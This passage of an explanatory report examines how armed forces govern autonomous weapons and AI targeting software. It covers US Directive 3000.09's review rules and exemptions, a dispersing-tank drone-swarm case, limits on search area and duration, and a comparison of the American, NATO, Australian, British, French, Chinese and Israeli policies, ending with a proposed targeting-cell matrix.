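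The directive also requires controls that show trained operators which actions they must take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

A more precise standard could easily be worse. Requiring an operator to study each target for thirty seconds would make a missile-defence gun useless, but might allow far too little time before a strike on a house. A flexible standard, however, makes it hard to show that a weapon fails to meet it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the US standard has no formal or agreed definition, and that the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness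 as deliberate in 2016. The article finds "meaningful human control", the standard that many states and campaigners prefer, equally ambiguous.

The standard also concerns the weapon's design, and a system can allow its crew plenty of judgment even if they exercise very little. The directive separately requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement and to use "appropriate care", a phrase it also leaves undefined.

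### Which weapons need senior approval

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice, and the officials check different things each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
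| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | The controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
| Limits and risks | The design respects the commander's intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | A monitoring regime can detect changes in environment, data or use that might cause failures |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that staff can reprogram the system quickly |
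| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Formal development of a major programme starts at "Milestone B", a set point in the Pentagon's buying process. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so engineers can try out a good deal of autonomy before they need approval from senior officials.

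A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved and fall outside the earlier approval. This rule works reasonably well for a new missile variant but is harder to apply to a drone whose recognition software changes every few weeks, because a year of small updates may add up to a substantial change without any single update triggering a review. The directive separately requires testers to check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features.

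Monitoring AI systems after deployment may be difficult. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). This does not show that anyone broke the directive, because the auditors were applying a 2021 memo on responsible AI and some of the projects were tools rather than weapons.

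Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend crewed platforms, or bases with personnel, against very fast or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as some jammers do

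The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not mention fast or massed attacks, so as worded it is broader than the one for crewed ships. The word "materiel" also protects people less than it seems to, because an attacking aircraft or speedboat is materiel even with a crew aboard. An exempt weapon could therefore kill people without selecting a person as its target.

A weapon exempt from senior review still goes through the ordinary testing and legal reviews. Someone must also decide that the exemption applies, and the directive requires the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to make programmes document that decision before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

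The deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review for "urgent military need" has few safeguards. The officials who would conduct the review may also request the waiver, and the directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires that Congress be told of any waiver, and an earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

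The public learns much less. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)). The department was still "largely unforthcoming" three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review ever stops a weapon. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the text alone can't establish that, because it sets out how officials may approve such weapons and does not prohibit them.

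Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, reviewed the first version of the Pentagon's directive on these weapons in 2013. It welcomed the directive as in effect the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but objected that senior officials could approve exceptions or waive the required review, and that the policy bound only the Defense Department, not agencies such as the CIA. The 2023 version kept both features. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that it never intended a ban and that a review is still stricter than ordinary procurement. The objection is strongest as a warning against treating the directive as a prohibition.

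### Why one label per weapon fails

Public debate more often uses the "loop" terms. A human *in the loop* selects or approves the targets, a human *on the loop* watches the weapon and can stop it, and a weapon with the human *out of the loop* acts without human approval or supervision. These terms correspond only roughly to the directive's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous categories, because the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Supervised weapons therefore need senior review unless an exemption applies, however closely the operator watches.

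The loop terms also don't specify which decision the human takes part in. In April 2026 the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine to envisage a move from "human in the loop" systems to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the Pentagon decides which decisions are critical. A person may approve the mission while software chooses the target, or approve the target after software has narrowed the options to three.

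Labelling equipment has a further problem, because a drone's category can change with its settings, as the Patriot's does. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop". They can recognise and track targets, coordinate as a swarm and complete a mission while one person supervises. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. According to Just Security, the drone could be autonomous, but its design and operating procedure reportedly make it semi-autonomous in use.

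If the Pentagon fielded such a drone and meant to use its autonomous mode, the directive would require senior review even if crews normally selected the targets. The drone would be exempt if the Pentagon intended only semi-autonomous use. Two identical airframes could therefore fall into different categories because of a software setting and a documented intention. This is a sensible way to regulate use, but it depends on reliable control over that setting. If a unit can enable autonomous attack in the field, a finding made at the factory is a poor guide to what the drone will do.

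A drone that loses communications mid-flight can be hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives into its target), could pursue a selected target after losing their link. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose targets at Russian airfields, and the drones could adjust course and carry on if the signal failed. In both cases, the drone remains semi-autonomous if it only finishes an attack on a target that a person selected, but it becomes autonomous if it loses that target and chooses another.

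Disputes about past attacks are hard to settle for the same reason. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that pursued convoys and retreating fighters without needing a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and states that an operator carries out the drone's strikes. Investigators can't tell from the drone's technical capabilities who chose the targets in Libya. They would need its settings and the mission records.

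### A tank formation disperses

A case in Just Security tests the directive's definition of a target group. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. When the swarm arrives twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the drones may look for them.

The attack appears semi-autonomous at launch, since the commander has selected one particular formation. If a reconnaissance drone has followed every tank since then, the swarm can still attack the same eight vehicles, and the commander's choice of target remains valid. His estimate of civilian harm may no longer be valid, because he considered tanks in a field and one of them may now be beside a school. The law requires him to take feasible precautions for the attack that will actually happen, so someone needs to check the new surroundings.

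Suppose instead that nobody has tracked the tanks but the communications link works. The swarm can search, send back images and wait for an operator to choose targets. This is also semi-autonomous, and the operator makes a new judgment about each attack.

In the difficult version, the drones have neither tracking nor a link. They carry images of the tank model and can attack anything that matches, but they can't detect whether a tank belonged to the original formation. They are selecting targets by type, which the directive expressly excludes from its definition of a specific target group. The better reading is that the swarm has become an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon has approved it only for semi-autonomous use, the swarm must stop.

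A commander's intention to destroy the formation wherever it went can't help a drone tell one tank from another of the same model. He could still cite that intention as an objection, because the directive ties the time and area of an engagement to the intentions of commanders and operators. He could also use the rule for homing missiles to argue that the only tanks nearby are almost certainly the ones he selected. That argument would be persuasive in an empty valley a minute after launch.

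After twenty minutes it is much weaker. If the tanks average 30 kilometres an hour across country, each could be up to 10 kilometres from its last known position, anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The circle may also contain other tanks, as well as tractors and lorries that the software could mistake for tanks.

Any enemy tank is normally a lawful target, so the commander could have ordered the swarm to attack every one in the area. But that different order would require a weapon approved for autonomous use, and he would have to consider the risk to civilians across the whole area. Approving an attack on one formation does not show that he has considered that wider risk.

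Just Security considers it unclear whether the commander could bear command responsibility if the swarm then broke the law. The term fits awkwardly because it normally concerns a superior's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and a drone can't commit a crime. A court would more naturally examine the commander's own decision to launch, including whether he knew that the swarm would keep searching. Filler's argument that commanders answer for systems they cannot reliably understand also supports examining that decision. If the swarm's designers or the officials who approved it hid from him that it would keep searching, they would bear most of the responsibility.

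### Limiting autonomy by conditions

The commander could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating what the swarm may do if the tanks scatter. For example, he could allow it to search within 2 kilometres of the formation's last position for ten minutes and make up to eight attacks, but require it to avoid anything close to a building. The swarm would still need approval as an autonomous weapon, but he could now assess what he was authorising.

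The limits work together because an error rate that is tolerable in a small area can be unacceptable in a large one. The expected number of mistaken attacks is about *d × A × p*, where *d* is the number of similar-looking civilian vehicles per square kilometre, *A* is the area searched, and *p* is the chance that the software mistakes one of them for a tank. As an invented example, suppose there is one such vehicle for every 2 square kilometres and the software mistakes 2% of them for tanks. Searching the full 314 square kilometres would produce about three mistaken attacks, if the swarm had enough drones. Searching only within 2 kilometres of the last position would cover about 12.6 square kilometres and produce about 0.13 mistaken attacks.

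Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, makes a similar point about anti-radar weapons in *Army of None* (2018). The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy drone both home in on radar signals. HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so its crew normally fires it at a radar they already know about. Harpy can search a larger area for more than two and a half hours and attack a radar that nobody had detected at launch, so the drone, rather than a person, chooses which radar to attack.

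Phalanx, the close-in gun on many warships, comes closest to an agreed example of acceptable autonomy. It fires at fast objects approaching the ship within a few kilometres, when a missile may be seconds from impact. The crew decides when to enable its automatic mode and can stop it. This use fits the directive's exemption for defending crewed platforms. Few opponents of autonomous weapons object to it, since it usually targets missiles and there are few civilians on the open sea.

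That acceptance depends on what surrounds the gun. In 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and several rounds hit the nearby battleship *Missouri*. The US military later used Phalanx guns on land to protect bases in Iraq. They were still supervised defensive weapons, but they needed an additional limit near a city, so the military loaded them with rounds that destroyed themselves in the air to avoid falling on the people below.

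Loitering munitions are harder to agree on because they vary so much. Comparing their conditions with those of Phalanx shows where the disagreement lies.

| Condition | Phalanx on a warship | Loitering munition that hunts radars | Loitering munition that recognises vehicles or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Fast objects approaching the ship | Radar signals of chosen types | Objects that resemble its training images |
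| Area | A small zone around the ship | Potentially hundreds of square kilometres | Wherever its battery or fuel can take it |
| Duration | While the crew enables automatic mode | Up to several hours | Minutes to hours |
| Number of engagements | Several, until the crew stops it or ammunition runs out | Usually one per munition | One per munition, but many in a swarm |
| Civilians nearby | Usually few at sea | Depends on where the radar stands | Often likely, especially in towns |
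| Ability to abort | The crew is beside the controls | Only with a suitable design and a working link | Only with a suitable design and a working link |

Russia's V2U drone is the clearest current example of the last type. Ukrainian intelligence reported its use in February 2025, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without a link to an operator. CSIS considers it the closest any country has come to complete autonomy and states that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, but the same paper later contradicts this by describing Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The reports on the V2U come largely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and do not establish how often the drone chooses its own targets.

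That uncertainty matters less for a rule about conditions. A force could ban such a drone from attacking people but allow it to attack armoured vehicles for twenty minutes at a time in a defined area that civilians have left. It could do this whether or not analysts agree to call the drone fully autonomous.

Conditions on autonomy also have weaknesses. A drone that navigates by satellite may not detect that it has left its permitted area if the enemy jams its signal. An order to stop can't reach it without a link, so a timer or a fuel limit may be the more dependable safeguard. The presence of civilians is the hardest condition to program, because a camera can't see inside a building and an area that was empty in the morning may fill by noon. A force that can't check this condition has to compensate with a smaller area or a shorter time, or require a person to approve each target.

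The Pentagon could write these limits into the approvals it gives under the directive. Officials must already verify that a weapon keeps to a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, but the directive sets no maximum for either. An approval could state the permitted targets, the largest area, the longest flight and the number of attacks, which would make it much easier to tell when a change was substantial. For example, a drone approved to hunt tanks for twenty minutes would need a new review before it was used to hunt lorries for two hours.

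## What have armed forces committed to in writing?

Armed forces have mostly published principles, and few limits as specific as a maximum search area or flight time. A principle names a quality that AI or its users should have, such as reliability or accountability, while a limit forbids an act. For example, "AI must be reliable" is a principle, and "no weapon may attack a person unless an officer has approved that attack" is a limit. An officer can tell before a strike whether it would break that limit, and an investigator can tell afterwards. To apply the principle, they would first have to agree how reliable the software must be, against which targets and in what surroundings.

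### American and NATO principles

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Responsibility means that personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the systems they develop and use. Equity means that the department works to reduce unintended bias. Traceability means that staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods. Reliability means that a system has a defined use and that the department tests it for that use throughout its life. Governability comes closest to a limit, because people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An inspector can check whether the switch exists, but the principle doesn't specify whether a timer is enough for a drone flying beyond radio contact.

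A strike could satisfy all five principles even if an officer takes ten seconds to approve it and the target is a man whom software has ranked first on a list. In this example, the software has passed its tests and records its data, staff can switch it off, and the officer accepts responsibility. Whether the strike satisfies the principles depends on what the department considers appropriate care.

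The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn the principles, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to comply with them. The Pentagon may drop that requirement when it updates the directive. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, sets a general requirement for AI that roughly covers reliability and governability but leaves out bias and traceability. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not hold the department to a standard stricter than the law.

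American diplomacy has moved in the same direction. The United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on changes to a UN text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version omitted earlier references to reliability and traceability, two of the Pentagon's own principles.

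NATO adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They follow the American list closely, with lawfulness added. When the alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it kept the six principles and focused on newer matters such as generative AI and shared testing. The principles don't reserve any decision for a human. All members must agree to a shared NATO text, and they disagree about autonomous weapons, so an ally that wants a firmer limit has to write its own.

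### Australia's accountable officers

Australia has been more precise about who is accountable for an AI system. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), issued in March 2026, requires personnel to use AI lawfully, follow five principles similar to NATO's, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. The policy covers research, purchase, use and disposal, and applies to advisory software as well as weapons.

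Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for its actions and outcomes. This officer must document and formally accept the system's risks, limitations and controls. When the capability moves from one stage to the next, for example from purchase into service, the department must record who takes over. Officers may delegate authority but remain accountable. An auditor can check whether these duties were met, since a missing document or an unnamed official would be a clear breach.

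The Accountable Officer must also ensure that the system has an appropriate "control model", meaning a description of how people control it and how it interacts with other machines. The policy gives three examples: direct human oversight and supervision, human-machine teaming, and machine-machine teaming. It doesn't rule out any of them for any weapon. The first example covers both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control, so an officer could move a weapon from one to the other without changing the category of its control model.

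The policy describes human judgement as "central" to lawful and responsible use, but it lists no decision that only a human may take. If an Accountable Officer decided that humans would only supervise a drone that attacks people, the policy would identify whom to blame but would not forbid the decision. The law might forbid it, and Australia must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Lower-level procedures might also forbid it, since the policy relies on further layers of rules and training.

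The Accountable Officer is also somewhat removed from the strike, since the department's examples of suitable officials are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who buy, maintain or design equipment. Commanders who approve attacks are accountable for their own contributions, but the policy doesn't specify what they must check.

Britain has a comparable post, the Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, this official is responsible for making sure that an organisation has the right policies, processes and ways of referring problems upwards. The Australian official answers for a particular capability instead, which should make it easier to find the responsible person when a single system fails.

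### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) comes closer to setting a limit. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and calls weapons without it "not acceptable". The Bishop of Oxford quoted the words "not acceptable" when he asked ministers whether they would support a treaty, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022).

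How much this forbids depends on what counts as involvement. The ministry accepts either real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". A British weapon may therefore choose and attack targets while nobody watches, if someone has set its limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship that may need to open fire faster than a person can react when hypersonic missiles attack it. A minister later gave Parliament the same two options and example, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*.

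The policy doesn't specify how narrow the parameters must be. An officer who lets drones search for and attack "military vehicles" across a province for a week has still set parameters. The ministry could decide that this is inappropriate in context, but the published wording doesn't require it to.

Britain told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined such weapons as those that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. This definition is nearly circular, because Britain promises only to avoid weapons with less human involvement than it considers appropriate.

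The more detailed rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a joint service publication that applies across British defence and puts the 2022 policy into effect. Its first part is a directive. The Cove identifies the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight". Oversight need not mean the same thing as involvement, since someone who sets a weapon's limits before an attack is involved in it but may not oversee it. *JSP 936 Part 1* describes implementation as "an ongoing process" and warns against accidentally handicapping research and development.

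Documents addressed to industry put more weight on speed. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out what the UK Ministry of Defence wants from suppliers for a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. One of its guiding principles, "Assume automation; prove trust", calls for machine-speed operations with explainable software and records that nobody can alter. The network's core team also holds that legal and ethical work "must accelerate tempo", according to a UK Defence Journal report on research by Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill. This demand is reasonable if it means involving lawyers early, but it gives a legal adviser little support when the right advice is to wait.

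Under the book's rule for the targeting cycle, humans must "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this gives the decisions to the software. The drafters almost certainly meant the reverse, because human operators validate the AI's output in the accompanying scenario. The wording still matters because companies are supposed to learn from this document what to build.

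Britain's defence leaders wrote to all staff in June 2026, promising a legal and ethical framework for AI and a plan for doctrine, tactics and procedures. In the letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), they set no limits on autonomy and asked staff to "be bold". According to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, the ministry has replaced the ethics panel that helped to write the 2022 principles with an AI Expert Advisory Group. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) note that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. They call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI.

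### Has Britain decided to let AI choose targets?

At the end of May 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the human role in targeting and that some officials wanted to make it optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the paper that he favoured keeping a human in the loop, but that forces must be able "to take the human out of the loop when required". He argued that Britain's adversaries wouldn't care about keeping a human involved. He said his views were consistent with existing policy.

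Because Carns spoke on the record, the report is good evidence of a debate, but it does not show that the government had made a decision. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeated the story without a second source for the British claim. The government had begun a review of its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems that February, and Britain later changed prime minister. The published standard had not changed by early December, when Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must still have human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

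The newspaper also overstated the existing rule by saying that humans should always choose the targets. The 2022 policy lets a person set parameters and leave the choice to the weapon. Carns said that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". Britain therefore allowed some attacks without a person approving each one before the debate began. A real change would be to extend that permission to new targets or settings, such as people in a town, or to accept weapons for which nobody had set parameters.

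### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US Joint Staff approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the revision through Bloomberg News, whose reporters reviewed the changes.

The predicted shift to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" appears in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The word "actions" is broad enough to cover both sending a drone to take a second look at a building, which could reduce mistakes, and beginning an attack unless an officer stops it in time. The latter would reverse the ordinary procedure, which requires someone to approve an attack before it happens.

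The chapter is a forecast, and commanders can't treat it as permission to field such systems. Weapons would still have to go through the reviews in Directive 3000.09. But officers use doctrine to plan training and decide what equipment to request, so a forecast in doctrine can influence what the forces later buy.

The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation can't replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. The doctrine says AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply any. The update to Directive 3000.09 might not provide them either, unless the Pentagon extends the directive to software that only advises.

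A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The first statement describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict a forecast of future practice. The second is consistent with automatic guns such as Phalanx only if the Pentagon doesn't count their software as AI. A statement to a reporter doesn't bind a commander, but the Pentagon could turn the assurance into policy if it wanted it to last.

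### Bans with narrow definitions in France and China

France and China both reject some weapons outright, but they define those weapons so narrowly that the bans cover few weapons armies are likely to want.

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body, distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from partially autonomous ones. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own operating rules beyond the framework people had set, and could decide to act without any assessment by military command. The committee advised France to renounce such weapons, in line with the government's earlier position, but to continue research to defend against them. A partially autonomous weapon may identify, classify and engage targets, but only under human command and within limits of time, space and action. The committee considered these weapons acceptable under certain conditions.

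The French definition of a fully autonomous weapon is narrower than the American definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone that hunts tanks for twenty minutes in an area chosen by a commander is autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because it selects its own targets. In French terms it would probably be only partially autonomous, because the commander set its limits and it can't change them. A French promise not to build fully autonomous weapons therefore still allows some weapons that Americans call autonomous. But the French distinction protects the commander's role in setting limits, which the American definition leaves out.

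China told UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it did not propose a ban on developing them. It listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and proposed banning them. It accepted highly autonomous weapons that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

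If a weapon must have all five features for the ban to apply, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch. An army would also have little reason to buy a weapon that it couldn't stop and that killed indiscriminately, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China's requirement of human control could be stricter, since operators may be unable to suspend a drone that has lost its link. But these are diplomatic papers and don't show what orders Chinese officers receive.

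### Israel's account of its procedure

Israel has described its rules mainly in reply to criticism. In June 2024 its military published an explanation of the software it used in Gaza, including Habsora ("the Gospel"), which points analysts to possible targets. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military said that analysts must investigate each suggestion independently and then get an authorised officer's approval. It denied that its tools select targets for attack autonomously, and said that they "do not generate orders for strikes". It described another system, Lavender, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not by itself make someone a lawful target.

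The Israeli account is more specific about procedure than the American, NATO or Australian principles because it names two things people must do before a strike. It doesn't state how much evidence the analyst needs or how long the check should take, and Israeli intelligence officers have disputed how thorough the checks were. It is also a public defence of past conduct, and outsiders can't compare it with the orders analysts received.

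### The texts compared

| Text | What it forbids | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles, 2020 | No specific use of AI | Judgment and care, testing, a means of switching systems off | Which decisions need a human |
| NATO principles, 2021, kept in 2024 | Unlawful use | Human responsibility; traceable and reliable systems | Whether allies may use autonomous weapons |
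| Australian policy, March 2026 | Unlawful use; passing accountability to a machine | A named official, documented risks and a control model | Which control model suits which weapon |
| British policy, 2022 | Weapons without context-appropriate human involvement | Live supervision or pre-set parameters | How narrow the parameters must be |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026, as Bloomberg describes it | No specific use of AI | Caution about over-reliance; commanders' responsibility | The ethical guidelines it calls for |
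| French ethics committee, 2021 | Weapons that can exceed the framework people set | Limits on time, space and action | How wide those limits may be |
| Chinese UN papers, 2018 and 2022 | Lethal weapons with five extreme features | Human control and the ability to suspend | Most weapons with an off switch |
| Israeli statement, 2024 | Strike orders generated by software | An analyst's check and an officer's approval | The standard of evidence and the time for each check |

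### Does the right human role depend on the setting?

British and American officials defend flexible wording by arguing that different settings call for different human roles. They are right that settings differ, since in missile defence there is often no time for a person to approve each shot. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, armed forces have used automatic air-defence systems for more than 20 years, and one report puts them in 89 countries.

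The British ministry adds that limits imposed early would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compares AI to electricity, saying that engineers planning a large system decide what it should achieve, then deal with electrical safety during design and use. The comparison works well for software that schedules repairs but less well for weapons, because wiring a ship doesn't transfer the decision to fire from a person to a machine. Limits on decisions also go out of date more slowly than limits on technology. A ban on attacking a person without an officer's approval would mean the same thing after several generations of software, though enemy jamming could make obeying it a greater military disadvantage.

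Even if the right human role varies, a ministry can write a rule for each setting. It could accept pre-set parameters for defence against missiles at sea but require individual approval for every attack on a building. The hypersonic missile example justifies only the first rule. It is no reason to leave the human role undefined when officers have watched a house for three days and have time to discuss whether to strike it.

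Christian Enemark, a professor who gave evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, thought the British concept was promising but needed more work. Computer Weekly reported that Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a slight overstatement, because the British wording would exclude a weapon for which no person had set any bounds. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, similarly criticised the American standard as "ambiguous and possibly elastic".

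The ministry could reply that it works out the detail for each weapon. In its policy, it promises to determine the necessary human involvement as systematically as it conducts legal reviews, and those decisions may be precise. It has good reasons to keep some of them secret, since an enemy who knew a drone's search area could stay outside it. But the ministry could publish the categories without the numbers. An enemy would gain little from knowing whether any British weapon may attack people without an officer approving each attack.

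Flexible wording also makes it hard to tell when a policy has changed. Carns could propose taking the human out of the loop and plausibly claim to be following the 2022 policy, because that policy never specified when a human had to be in the loop. If Britain had adopted a written limit, ministers would have had to amend it, and Parliament could have asked them why.

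## How does a principle become a rule that a targeting cell can follow?

A targeting cell is the group of staff who prepare strikes and put them to a commander for approval. The scenario that The Cove published in July 2026 is set in one such cell and allows the commander ninety seconds and the legal officer thirty. The partner's software makes its recommendation at 0247, with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours working out the target's movements.

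With no published Australian doctrine to follow, the commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", makes up a question for the partner's staff, and authorises the strike. Civilian harm stays within the estimate, but the commander thinks about the decision for six months.

The ninety-second limit has weak support. The Cove's *The 90-Second War*, which preceded the scenario, takes it from a website's account of analysts' projections. According to the article's endnote, neither the Pentagon nor US Central Command has validated it. The same article calculates that people had less than 48 seconds to review each target when American and Israeli forces made about 900 strikes on Iran in twelve hours. That is true only if one team reviewed every strike in turn, since fifty teams working in parallel would have had forty minutes for each.

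The commander in the scenario also had more time than it seems. The target was one of seven on a list that the coalition's operations centre had been working on since the previous shift. The Australians could therefore have checked most of the evidence hours before the final window opened, and a useful rule would have required them to do so.

### A matrix with 45 cells

The Cove wants Australia's defence department to publish a matrix that sets a standard for each kind of situation. It has three dimensions:

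- targeting phase: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; target development; target acquisition; target engagement; effects assessment
- tempo: deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive
- AI role: decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution

Five phases, three tempos and three roles make a table of 45 cells, each of which would become a line of doctrine. The Cove deliberately leaves them empty. The format would be familiar to staff, since American planners already use an attack-guidance matrix with instructions for each phase and type of munition (Deveraux 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph).

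Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, also argue for varying autonomy by phase. They would give software more latitude in gathering and classifying intelligence, but require immediate human approval when it designates or engages a target. They accept some delay because people can use the time to assess proportionality and the risk to civilians. But their rule, if applied strictly, would stop a ship's gun from firing automatically at a missile. The matrix could avoid that problem because it also includes tempo and the software's role.

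The matrix still omits the difference between attacking a person and attacking an object. A single cell would cover both a gun firing at a missile and a drone firing at a man in a street, as long as both were time-sensitive engagements that the software carried out itself. Adding this distinction would double the matrix to 90 cells, more than a unit could reasonably learn. Starting with defaults would be simpler. The software executes the attack in 15 of the 45 cells, and one sentence forbidding it to attack people would settle the most serious question in all 15.

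### Three cells filled in

The entries below are an illustration and do not come from The Cove or any armed force.

| | Surveillance, deliberate, decision support | Engagement, time-sensitive, recommendation | Engagement, time-sensitive, recommendation with execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Software searches a week of drone images for command posts | Software recommends a strike on a man in a moving car | Missiles approach a base whose guns can fire automatically |
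| Who decides | An analyst decides whether to open a target file | The officer with authority for such strikes approves this attack | The base commander decides to switch on automatic fire |
| On what evidence | The original images, and any other reports on the site | A second source that the software did not use, a current view of the car and an up-to-date estimate of civilian harm | Warning of an attack, and confirmation that no friendly or civilian aircraft are in the area |
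| When the machine may act | It may sort and flag images at any time, but may not add a target to the list | Never; if time runs out, the recommendation lapses | It may fire at objects within a set speed, direction and distance until the operator stops it or the set period ends |

The second and third cells have the same phase and tempo, but the machine may fire only in the third. There the commander can judge the main risks before switching the guns on, because few other objects move like a missile. No comparable setting could establish in advance that the man in the car is a lawful target.

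The first cell can undermine the second, even though it looks harmless. Suppose the software flags a house, an analyst opens a file on it, and the software later recommends a strike on someone who visits. If the file doesn't record that the lead came from the software, the commander may mistake the file for independent confirmation of the recommendation. The rule for the first cell should therefore require analysts to record where each lead came from.

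### Five procedures in ninety seconds

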